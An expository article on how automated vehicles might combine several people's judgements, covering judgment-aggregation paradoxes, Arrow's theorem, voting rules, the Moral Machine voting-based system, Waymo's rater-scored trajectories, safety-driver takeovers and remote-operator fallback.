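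The judges can manipulate the result too. C opposes slowing but would lose a vote on the premises. By falsely claiming that the vehicle could stop in time, C could reverse the majority on that premise and make the vehicle continue. List explains that a rule avoids this kind of manipulation only if its answer to each question depends solely on the votes on that question, and extra support for an answer never counts against it. Having different people answer each question, or hiding the rule that links the answers to the action, would make such manipulation harder.

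### Finding the nearest consistent answers

Distance-based rules select the consistent set of answers that is closest overall to the judges' answers, without ranking the questions by priority. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the questions on which two sets differ. The pedestrian rule allows four consistent sets.

| Step out / unable to stop / slow | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Total |
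| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes / yes / yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes / no / no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No / yes / no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No / no / no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first three sets tie, so the vehicle still needs a tie-breaking rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* reports the same tie for the court example.

It also describes Duddy and Piggins's objection that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. A and B disagree about slowing only because they disagree about whether the vehicle could stop, but the table gives them a distance of 2. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one set of answers into the other. On this measure, A is 1 away from both B and C, and B and C are 2 apart. The totals become 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the vehicle slows.

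Both versions guarantee consistent answers, but the only explanation for those answers is that they were the best compromise. Both can also take a lot of computation, because the number of consistent sets of answers grows from four with two independent premises to more than a million with twenty. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, calls the amount of computation required a strong shortcoming of judgement aggregation, although better optimisation methods may reduce it.

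### When agreement or probabilities avoid the paradox

Majority voting gives consistent answers if the judges differ only in how cautious they are. List shows that it does so whenever the judges can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the majority's answers are then those of the middle judge. One of List's examples orders people from risk-averse to risk-taking.

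A, B and C cannot be arranged in this line. C alone rejects the first premise, B alone rejects the second, and A alone wants to slow, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. Such patterns are likely when judges have noticed different things, for example if B knows that the brakes are good and C has seen the pedestrian step back.

Another option is to accept an answer only if enough judges support it. When the contradiction involves three statements, more than two-thirds of the judges must accept each one to guarantee consistency. With three judges this means all of them, so the group in the table would reach no verdict. A vehicle could slow by default when there is no verdict, but that default would then determine its action in the cases where judges disagree. Giving one person authority, such as a safety driver who can take over, also removes the contradiction.

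Probabilities are a better solution if there is time to collect them. As List notes, a weighted average of consistent probability assignments is always consistent. But the developer must ask each judge for the probability that both premises are true, rather than average the probabilities for each premise and multiply the averages. Suppose one judge gives the premises probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and both think the premises are independent. Each judge then gives a probability of 0.09 that both are true, so the average is also 0.09. Averaging each premise separately gives 0.5 for both, and multiplying these gives 0.25. If the threshold for slowing is 0.10, the vehicle continues at 0.09 but slows at 0.25.

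### Ranking three manoeuvres

Now suppose the judges rank three manoeuvres. The vehicle can brake hard, steer away from the kerb, or hold its speed and position.

- A ranks them brake, steer, hold.
- B ranks them steer, hold, brake.
- C ranks them hold, brake, steer.

Of three judges, two prefer braking to steering, two prefer steering to holding, and two prefer holding to braking. This is Condorcet's paradox. If the vehicle compared two manoeuvres and then compared the winner with the third, the third would win, whichever manoeuvre it was. Choosing the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements doesn't help either, because the three judges' own rankings tie for the fewest, with four each.

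In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule cannot solve this problem in general. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of rankings
- always produce a group ranking without cycles
- put one option above another whenever every judge does
- decide the order of any two options only from how the judges order those two
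- avoid making one judge a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the group's

Some of these requirements matter less for a vehicle than for an election. A vehicle needs only one action, so it could do without a complete ranking. Even without one, two of the three judges in the cycle above would prefer a different manoeuvre to whichever one the vehicle chose.

Restricting the rankings is more promising. If the only options were holding speed, easing off and braking hard, a designer could order them on one scale of caution. Suppose each judge has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. With an odd number of judges, the middle judge's favourite then beats every other option in a majority vote. Steering doesn't belong on this scale, because it may move risk from the pedestrian to somebody in the next lane. Judges may also reasonably rank the middle option last,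 for instance if they fear a slight slowdown would encourage the pedestrian to cross but leave the vehicle too little room to stop.

Designers can also collect more than rankings. Suppose the judges estimate the percentage chance that each manoeuvre will injure somebody, and all possible injuries are equally bad.

| | Brake | Steer | Hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| Judge B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
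| Judge C | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 2.3 | 3.7 | 11.3 |

The rankings are the same as before, but braking now has the lowest average risk and the cycle is gone. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the method also uses the size of the differences. However, one exaggerated estimate can change the result. The method also needs scores that mean the same thing to every judge. A probability of injury is more likely to meet this condition than a comfort rating from 1 to 5, since developers can at least partly check it against what happens.

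### Three voting rules, three manoeuvres

If rankings are all that is available, the choice of rule can matter a great deal. Suppose seven judges rank four options.

| Number of judges | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Hold | Ease off | Brake | Steer |
| 2 | Ease off | Brake | Steer | Hold |
| 1 | Brake | Steer | Hold | Ease off |

A Condorcet-consistent rule chooses any option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Holding beats easing off by five votes to two, and beats braking and steering by four to three, so the vehicle holds.

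The Borda rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Easing off gets 14 points, holding 13, braking 11 and steering 4, so the vehicle eases off. A maximin rule chooses the option whose worst position on any ballot is highest. Braking is the only option that nobody ranks last, so the vehicle brakes. (Some voting theorists also use the name "maximin" for a different rule, based on head-to-head votes.)

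Suppose a parked lorry makes steering impossible, and the judges rank the other three options in the same order as before. Under the Borda rule, with two points for a first place and one for a second, holding gets 9 points, easing off 8 and braking 4. The vehicle now holds, although nobody has changed their mind about holding or easing off. Under maximin, all three options tie because each has at least one judge who ranks it last. Holding is still the Condorcet winner.

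So a developer who uses Borda or maximin needs to list the available manoeuvres carefully, because even an option that nobody would choose can affect the result. A Condorcet-consistent rule avoids this when one option beats all the others, but it needs a backup rule for cycles. None of the three rules accounts for how dangerous an option is. The four judges who want to hold may see almost no difference between holding and easing off, while the two who rank holding last may expect it to kill somebody.

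### Being fair to the judges

Maximin is an egalitarian rule because it is meant to protect the judge who likes the result least. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to linked judgements in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* and mention self-driving cars as one use. They measure a judge's dissatisfaction by the Hamming distance between the judge's answers and the group's.

Their maximin property requires the group to minimise the largest distance between its decision and any judge's own judgements. Their equity property requires it to minimise the largest gap between judges' distances, so that everyone is about equally dissatisfied. They prove that no rule satisfies both properties, and that any rule satisfying either one sometimes overrules a consistent majority and sometimes gives judges a reason to lie.

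The equity rule can produce alarming results. Suppose only A and C are on the panel, with the same answers as in the first table. Both think that the vehicle could not stop in time, but they disagree about whether the pedestrian is about to step out. The rule selects "she is about to step out, the vehicle could stop in time, do not slow". This differs from each judge's answers in two places, so they are equally dissatisfied. The vehicle continues on the grounds that it could stop in time, which is the one claim that both judges reject.

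Egalitarian rules also give little weight to how many judges hold each view. Under either of Botan and colleagues' rules, ninety-nine judges who answer like A and one who answers like C produce the same result as one of each. The ninety-nine therefore cannot outvote the one, even if that judge has misread the scene.

Fairness to judges is therefore the wrong aim for factual questions. Making two safety drivers equally unhappy with a decision does not make the pedestrian safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly defends majority-based rules by arguing that the aim should be to reach the right decision rather than to distribute dissatisfaction fairly.

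The case for protecting a minority is stronger when judges represent people who bear the risk. A panel of mostly motorists could repeatedly outvote a wheelchair user on how much room vehicles should leave at crossings. Even then, the number of times the wheelchair user is outvoted is a poor measure of unfairness, because one lost vote could matter more to their safety than ten others. It would be better to limit the risk that any group of road users faces, whichever judge represents them.

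### Ruling options out before the vote

In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) argue that a group's preferences can lead to an outcome that violates safety or ethical principles. They propose adding these principles to the decision as constraints. A hard constraint excludes every option that violates it, while a soft constraint can be broken if doing so does more good overall. When the outcome is uncertain, they would limit the probability of a violation.

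They also ask whether the principles could count as an extra ballot. The seven-judge example suggests a problem, because an eighth ballot that ranked holding last would not make holding lose to any other option. A hard constraint that excluded holding would change the result under both the Borda and Condorcet-consistent rules, and easing off would win. Braking would still win under maximin.

A hard constraint can exclude an option that every judge ranks first, which violates one of Arrow's conditions. The violation is deliberate, and it is useful if the judges share a blind spot.

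But somebody still has to estimate whether an option breaks the constraint. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of hitting the pedestrian, which is far too high for real use but keeps the numbers simple. If she steps out, the vehicle will hit her half the time if it holds its speed and one time in twenty if it eases off. With the plain average of the original three estimates (0.133), the chance of hitting her is about 6.7% for holding and 0.7% for easing off, so the constraint excludes only holding. With the highest estimate (0.30), the chances are 15% and 1.5%, so it excludes both. With the lowest (0.02), it excludes neither. The developer therefore has to choose a pooling method before applying the constraint.

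Greene and colleagues offer preliminary, untested ideas. They acknowledge that a strict rule can produce an unacceptable result or fail to cover an unforeseen case. For example, a ban on crossing a solid line could exclude the only safe way round a child. If every available manoeuvre breaks a hard constraint, the vehicle will need an order of priority among the constraints.

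## Learning one driving policy from many people's preferences

A panel of judges cannot vote in the half second before a collision, so developers can collect judgements in advance and fit a model to them. This model can then score manoeuvres in scenes that nobody has rated. It becomes part of the driving policy, the software that chooses a manoeuvre from what the sensors detect. The judgements are therefore combined during training, where outsiders rarely see the process.

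### The voting-based system

The best-known attempt, now mainly of historical interest, is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). It used data from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors an automated car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should kill. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the harm had failed and the law gave no answer.

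The system starts by collecting comparisons. Each session on the website had 13 dilemmas, and the dataset has 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers: one for whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, one for whether they were crossing legally, 20 for the number of victims of each type (such as a female doctor, a pregnant woman or a dog), and one for the total number of victims.

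The next step is to fit a model for each voter. Voter $i$ has a list of weights $\beta_i$, one for each number, and the score of an outcome $x$ is the weighted sum $\beta_i \cdot x$. People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds random noise to the scores. The probability that the voter prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is then

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

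where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a voter's weights are −0.5 for each passenger killed and −0.8 for each pedestrian killed. Killing three passengers scores −1.5 and killing one pedestrian scores −0.8. The difference is 0.7, so the model predicts that this voter would choose to hit the pedestrian 76% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

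The researchers then average the weights over all the voters. They do this in advance because a car couldn't evaluate a million models in a split second. On the road, the car would use the averaged weights to score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model by comparing its choices with those of a Borda count over the individual voters' models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the choice, but this doesn't establish that the voters' models match their actual preferences. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 voters whose true preferences were known, 30 comparisons per voter produced the right group choice only 74.6% of the time. The Moral Machine had 23 features and less than half as many comparisons per voter.

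The researchers expected much of this error to cancel out across voters. That is reasonable for random slips, but not for a misunderstanding that many visitors shared. They also describe a related project on distributing donated food, in which a few dozen people involved in the work voted. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

The website's questions are a bigger problem. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that letting gender or profession affect who lives is contentious, and that the outcomes include no probabilities or degrees of harm. Without these, the questions cannot represent the case of the half-hidden pedestrian, who will probably stay on the kerb and might survive if she steps off it.

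### Why all the voting rules agreed

When seven judges ranked four manoeuvres, three voting rules produced three different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which the common voting rules agree.

One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that places it higher is at least as common as the same ranking with only those two options swapped. Among the seven judges, neither holding nor easing off swap-dominates the other. Four judges ranked holding first and easing off second, and none gave that ranking with the two swapped, so easing off doesn't swap-dominate holding. Two ranked easing off first and holding last, and none gave that ranking with the two swapped, so holding doesn't swap-dominate easing off either.

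In the averaged model, the option with the highest score always swap-dominates the rest. Any rule that treats all voters equally, all options equally, and never ranks an option lower because it gained support must select that option, at least as a joint winner. The Borda rule and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. In this model, the Borda rule's choice also stays the same when a losing option becomes unavailable, whereas in the earlier example the choice changed when a parked lorry made steering impossible.

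The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result by restricting which combinations of rankings can occur. In effect, it treats the public as noisy copies of one average voter. Suppose 70 out of 100 voters prefer holding speed by 5 points on the model's scale, and 30 prefer slowing by 15 points. Averaged over all 100 voters, the preference is for slowing by 1 point, so the averaged model predicts that 84% of them would choose to slow, but only 30% would. All the voting rules would select slowing from the predicted votes and holding speed from the real ones. The 98.2% match suggests that such cases were rare among the fitted models, but they could be common on a question that divides people sharply.

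Later work found that weaker conditions are enough. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) studies two of them. Under pairwise-majority dominance, one option is better than another if at least as many voters prefer it as prefer the other. Under position dominance, it is better if, for every place in the ranking, at least as many voters put it in that place or higher as put the other there. The two conditions can give different results. Suppose two voters rank the options brake, ease off, hold, and a third ranks them ease off, hold, brake. Braking beats easing off by two votes to one, but it does not position-dominate easing off, because all three voters put easing off in their top two and only two put braking there.

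With ordinary ballots, several well-known rules can select an option and leave out another that a majority prefers. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that many more rules respect these conditions once the preference model excludes cycles, and that all of these rules then select the same best option. They suggest that a designer could justify a decision by citing the good properties of all these rules. This seems too generous. The rules agree because the model excludes the kind of disagreement between people that makes the rules select different options, so the designer would first have to justify the model.

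### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how often averaging everyone's preference weights leads to the choice a minority prefers. The analysis assumes two groups, each made up of people with identical preferences. It scales the groups' weight vectors to the same length and spreads the options evenly in all directions.

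Suppose a vehicle's options differ in how much journey time they save and how much room they leave for wheelchair users at crossings. If 70% of people care only about time and the other 30% care only about room, the average weights are 0.7 for time and 0.3 for room. When the two groups disagree, the minority's option is chosen only if its gain in room is more than 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times its loss in time, both measured on the model's scale. That happens in 25.8% of disagreements, which is less than the minority's 30% share of the population.

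The general formula uses the angle $\varphi$ between the two groups' weights, which is 90° here. If the minority's share of the population is $\alpha$, the average points in a direction at an angle $\gamma$ from the majority's weights, where

$$\tan\gamma = \frac{\alpha \sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

and the minority wins a fraction $\gamma/\varphi$ of disputes. If the groups' weights are 150° apart, they disagree about five pairs of options in every six, and the same minority wins only 12.5% of disputes. It therefore has the least influence when it disagrees the most.

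"Tyranny" is a strong word for this result, because a majority vote on each dispute would give the minority nothing. It's also unclear whether 30% would be the right share, since wheelchair users may bear nearly all the risk at crossings.

The charge is more convincing when people answer strategically. Suppose the majority reports a weight of 0.90 for time and −0.43 for room, as if it wanted less room for wheelchair users. The average weight for room is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, so the minority loses every dispute and can't recover anything by changing its own answers. If the majority answered honestly, the minority could raise its share only from 25.8% to 28.2% by exaggerating.

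Feffer and colleagues prove that the larger group can always cancel the smaller group's report in this way. In any stable outcome, where neither group could do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Sometimes no stable outcome exists, and one group or the other always has a reason to change its answers. With a 30% minority, this happens once the groups' weights are more than about 155° apart.

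These results assume that each group can coordinate and report its weights directly. The more than one million website visitors who each answered a few picture questions were unlikely to do this. A dozen raters at the same company could coordinate much more easily, as could an industry body that tells its members how to answer a public consultation.

One alternative is to pick a person at random and use that person's weights, which removes any reason to lie. The minority would win 30% of disputes on average. But if the vehicle picked a new person for every scene, pedestrians could not predict what it would do. If a developer picked one person for the whole fleet, everybody on the road would be subject to that person's views, however extreme. Another option is to use the median of each weight, which is harder to manipulate. In the wheelchair example, though, both medians would be the majority's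 weights, so the minority would again win no disputes.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that an aggregation formula is not enough, and that disadvantaged groups need a real voice in a deliberation that reaches an outcome everyone can accept.

### Whom to count and what to ask

Even with a formula that treated minorities well, somebody would have to decide who belongs in the population. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single view for an AI system to discover, so the system's designers have to choose whose views to include (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these choices to the software, because any procedure for learning the answers depends on some initial choice. Baum compares this with the history of voting, in which men decided whether women could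 vote.

Baum gives vehicle speed as one example. Faster travel benefits the people inside, while slower travel uses less energy, which benefits almost everyone else. Baum cites a study in which differences in programming changed an automated vehicle's energy efficiency per mile by 13%. A vehicle that learned its driving style from its occupants' settings would give standing only to them.

The Moral Machine also involved all three choices. It gave standing to people who happened to visit a website, measured their views with dilemmas in which somebody was certain to die, and led to a system that averaged their weights equally. Using panels of licensed drivers instead denies standing to children, although the pedestrian in the Santa Monica collision was nine. Baum thinks that excluding children may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents care so much about them. That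 argument seems weaker for a road-safety panel with few parents on it.

Baum concludes that this weakens the case for basing an AI system's ethics on public opinion, since its designers can't avoid making ethical choices. But those choices are easier to challenge when they are public. Anyone can object to a published survey with equal weights and a stated sample, whereas few people outside a company will learn which preferences its engineers had in mind.

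Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a related argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (the 2020 paper is by Seth Baum). AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, often by training them on people's preferences. Baum and Slavkovik divide a moral decision into three stages: evaluating each option on the factors that matter, deciding which options are permissible, and choosing among the permissible ones. They also distinguish between combining values, combining uncertain outcomes and combining people's views, and polling people does only the last of these.

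Suppose a developer asks the public whether a vehicle should brake for the half-hidden pedestrian when a motorcyclist is close behind. Each respondent still has to weigh one person's injuries against another's and allow for the chance that neither is hurt. The developer has to decide whether a 60% vote against braking makes braking impermissible or just less attractive. If the developer trains a preference model directly on the answers, nobody can identify these decisions from its weights afterwards. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that adding up people's views only moves the moral choices, often to where they are harder to see.

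One response is to use public attitudes as evidence when deliberating about policy. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane call this approach collective reflective equilibrium in practice, and defend it in a 2021 paper that uses the Moral Machine as its main example. They argue that policymakers should take the public's preferences into account but not let them set policy directly. The aim of the deliberation is coherence between people's attitudes, their behaviour and competing ethical principles. Attitudes count for more where there is reasonable moral disagreement than where there is ethical consensus.

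Suppose a survey found that most people wanted vehicles to spare the young at the expense of the old, and to give cyclists extra room because a collision would hurt them more. A panel could reject the first preference as age discrimination and accept the second because it follows from a general principle of reducing harm. An averaged model would turn both into weights without making that distinction.

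The people running the deliberation could dismiss any attitude they disliked. Requiring them to publish their reasons would make this harder, though not impossible. The process is also too slow to label thousands of driving clips, but slowness matters little when setting general policy.

### Waymo's scored trajectories

In more recent datasets, people mostly judge how well a vehicle would be driving, not whom it should kill. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo released for end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns camera images into a planned path. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, selected for rare and difficult events such as a flock of birds on the road or a pedestrian behaving unexpectedly. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters and human reviewers together kept about 0.03% of the driving.

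For each scene used to evaluate models, a rater finds the moment when the vehicle has to make a decision. Software generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the following five seconds and narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. Raters select three of these, including at least one they consider appropriate, and score each from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a trajectory has several problems.

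These deductions imply an action threshold. If a safety problem loses 2 points and unnecessary braking loses 1, a policy that maximised its expected points would brake only when the probability of danger was above 1/(1+2), or about 0.33. All three estimates for the half-hidden pedestrian are below that, so the vehicle would continue. This calculation ignores the raters' extra deductions. The paper doesn't say that Waymo's own cars use these scores, but other developers have trained models on them.

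The raters could also see what other road users did next. If the pedestrian stayed on the kerb, a rater might well mark braking as unnecessary, even though it was reasonable at the time. Asking some raters to score the trajectories before seeing the outcome would show how much this affects the scores.

### How the Rater Feedback Score works

Waymo's Rater Feedback Score compares a model's planned trajectory with the three trajectories that people scored, using positions 3 and 5 seconds ahead. The plan receives the full score within a rectangle around each rated trajectory. For a vehicle that starts at 11 m/s or faster, the rectangle extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side at 3 seconds. At 5 seconds, these distances are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. The distances shrink at lower speeds and are halved below 1.4 m/s.

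If the plan is outside the rectangle, the score falls quickly. Let $s$ be the rater's score, and let $\Delta_{lng}$ and $\Delta_{lat}$ be the plan's distances from the rated trajectory along the road and across it. With $\tau_{lng}$ and $\tau_{lat}$ as the allowed distances, the credit is

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)} \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{lng}}{\tau_{lng}}, \frac{\Delta_{lat}}{\tau_{lat}}\right)$$

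The plan receives the highest of its three credits at each of the two times. The final score is the average of those two credits, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching the parked van at 6.2 m/s (about 14 mph). At that speed the rectangles are three-quarters of their full size, so the allowed distances along the road are 3.0 metres at 3 seconds and 5.4 metres at 5 seconds. A model's trajectory slows gradually, covering 15.6 metres in the first 3 seconds and 24 metres in the first 5. All the trajectories are straight.

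| Rated trajectory | Rater's score | Distance travelled at 3 s | Credit at 3 s | Distance travelled at 5 s | Credit at 5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down early | 10 | 12.0 m | 6.3 | 20.0 m | 10.0 |
| Stop | 8 | 6.0 m | under 0.1 | 6.0 m | under 0.1 |
| Hold speed | 6 | 18.6 m | 6.0 | 31.0 m | 3.0 |

At 3 seconds, the plan is 3.6 metres ahead of the best trajectory, so $d$ is 1.2 and the credit is 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. At 5 seconds it is within the rectangle and receives all 10 points. The final score is (6.3 + 10)/2, or about 8.2.

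The best match is a better choice than an average because averaging two good trajectories can produce a bad one. If a sofa is lying in the road, one good trajectory might pass 1.5 metres to its left and another 1.5 metres to its right, but their average would hit the sofa. Older measures also handle this case badly, because they compare a plan only with the path the vehicle actually took and so penalise a model for passing on the other side.

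The minimum score of 4 is harder to defend. A plan that drives into a pedestrian and a harmless plan that is far from all three rated trajectories both receive 4 points. Suppose one model drives perfectly in 95 of 100 scenes and causes a collision in the other five, while another drives safely in all 100 but loses one point in each for braking unnecessarily. The first would average 9.7 and the second 9.0. Anyone using this score to judge safety should therefore count the worst failures separately.

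Xu and colleagues don't report how many raters scored each scene or how often they agreed. Each trajectory has only one published score, which hides any disagreement. The best match is chosen from three trajectories, not three people. The three engineers who judged emergency braking reached barely acceptable agreement, so the number of raters and how often they agreed would be well worth publishing.

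The evidence that the score measures good driving is also limited. In Waymo's own test, scores rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as the researchers gave a model relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. This is encouraging evidence for the score, but it assumes that those changes improved the driving. The test is open-loop: no car carries out the plan, so other road users never react to it.

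### Training on the raters' scores

A score used to compare models can also become a training target. Poutine, one of the 2025 entries, used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce higher-scoring plans. It scored 7.986 on the hidden test set. AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path as its reward, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from this training mainly to its reward, but note that the two models used different training data and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the reward's effect.

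Seo and Joa (2026) have since reported a slightly higher score in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, with 8.135 on the hidden test set compared with 8.079 for DriveMA-4B, the best earlier published method. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an existing model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They left the model unchanged and added a small controller that sets how strongly the written reasoning influences the path at each step. This can help because the reasoning is sometimes wrong. In one scene, the reasoning included a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the original model followed it.

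The improvement over DriveMA-4B is 0.056 points. A model loses one point for unnecessary braking, so its score could move by 0.056 points if the raters changed their verdict on braking in about 6% of scenes. Many such changes would affect both models equally and cancel out, but without figures for rater agreement it's hard to say whether the gap reflects a real difference between the models.

Seo and Joa also tested their approach in a simulator where the vehicle's actions affected what happened next. It completed 262 of 300 scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the original model. At-fault collisions fell from 13 to 7. With one run per scene, differences of this size could be due to chance. The controller in that test was trained on recorded driving rather than raters' scores, so the test gives little evidence about whether higher-rated plans are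 safer.

### Learning from safety drivers' takeovers

Safety drivers produce another kind of preference data every time they take over. In *HG-DAgger* (2019), Kelly and colleagues had a person watch a learning policy drive and take control when it seemed to be getting into an unsafe situation. They added the person's corrections to the training data. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer and colleagues also learned from the moments when the supervisor did not intervene, which they treated as a sign that the behaviour was good enough.

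This has a clear advantage over the Moral Machine, because the judgements come from real driving and concern situations that the policy itself got into. But a safety driver not intervening is only weak evidence that the policy drove well, because the driver may not have noticed a pedestrian, or the danger may have passed before they could react. If drivers miss 10% of hazards, a method that counts not intervening as approval will learn that the policy handled those hazards well.

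When a policy learns from several supervisors' takeovers, its decisions can also depend on how many hours each supervisor works, probably without anybody intending it. Suppose three safety drivers all think that the half-hidden pedestrian has an 8% chance of stepping out. They take over when the risk is above 5%, 10% and 20% respectively, so only the first would intervene. If they work equal hours, a third of the recordings of such scenes contain a takeover. If the first driver works 60% of the hours, 60% of the recordings do. A policy that brakes whenever it predicts a takeover with a probability above one half would keep driving if the hours were equal, but brake if the first driver worked 60% of them.

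The policy can also wrongly link one driver's habits to driving conditions. If the most cautious driver works only at night, the data will contain more takeovers at night, and the policy may learn to brake more after dark even where the risk is the same as in daytime.

A developer can reduce both problems by recording who was supervising and estimating each person's caution separately. One way is to adapt the model from the voting-based system:

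$$P(\text{driver } i \text{ takes over in scene } x) = \Phi\big(r(x) - c_i\big)$$

Here $r(x)$ is how risky the scene seems to drivers in general, and $c_i$ is higher for a driver who tolerates more risk. If $r(x)$ is 0 and three drivers have $c_i$ values of −1, 0 and 1, the model predicts that they would take control 84%, 50% and 16% of the time, respectively. The developer can then choose one level of caution for the whole fleet and give reasons for it, regardless of which drivers happened to be working.

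This works only if the drivers supervise similar scenes, so the developer should rotate them across routes and times of day. The model also assumes that drivers differ only in caution. But one driver may take over more often because she is unusually good at spotting cyclists, and correcting for her "caution" would then discard useful information about the road. Showing all the drivers the same recorded scenes would help to distinguish caution from skill, because drivers who differ only in caution should rank the scenes in roughly the same order of risk.

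## Settling disagreement while the vehicle is moving

A policy trained on thousands of judgements can still leave it unclear what the vehicle should do, and a person supervising it can disagree with its plan. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels 13.9 metres every second, so there is little time to resolve either problem. Live systems mostly use a line of authority, a ranking fixed in advance that determines whose command prevails.

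A vote is slower than a single override because more people have to respond. Suppose three people watch the vehicle approach the half-hidden pedestrian and decide after 1, 2 and 4 seconds that it should brake. If any of them can override the software, braking starts after 14 metres. A majority vote delays it until 28 metres, and a unanimous vote until 56. Commands are also harder to combine than probabilities. If one person brakes to let a cyclist cross and another accelerates to clear the junction first, a compromise between the two could leave the vehicle in the cyclist's path.

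### From doubt to fallback

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote operators: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The companies' replies describe roughly the same sequence.

Remote assistance starts when the software detects a situation it has low confidence in handling. Motional's cars come to a safe stop and send the operator a description of the scene with a proposed plan. Waymo's software sometimes requests help even when its confidence is high enough to proceed.

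The question then goes to one operator. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said about 70 operators are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Sending each question to three operators would triple the work.

The operator may answer a factual question, approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against what the sensors now detect. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

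If nobody answers or the connection fails, the vehicle performs a fallback manoeuvre to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping at the side of the road. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless lorry pulling safely off the freeway. Motional may send staff to a car that nobody can help remotely.

Most of these operators cannot drive the vehicle. Tesla's can as a last resort, but they can take control only when the car's speed is 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

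A safety driver's takeover has fewer steps. The driver notices the danger and brakes, with no question to send and no connection to fail.

### How far the vehicle travels in the meantime

The communication delays in this table come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which draws on the letters and later correspondence. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

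| Delay | Seconds | Metres at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility, one way | 0.10 to 0.14 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Waymo, operators in the US, one way | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Nuro, one way | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Waymo, operators in the Philippines, one way | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 0.30 | 4.2 |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| Zoox, worst case | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| May Mobility, worst case | 0.50 | 6.9 |
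| Driver takes over after a prompt, average | about 2.7 | about 38 |

The last row is from a 2019 review by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, who combined take-over times from 129 studies. Many of the drivers in those studies were doing something else when the prompt came. A safety driver who is watching the road should react faster, but may get no prompt.

The communication delays don't include the time the operator needs to look at the scene and reply. Waymo says only that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If it took five seconds, a car still travelling at 50 km/h would cover 69 metres. It would travel about 4 of those metres while messages were in transit to and from an operator in the US, or about 7 with an operator in the Philippines.

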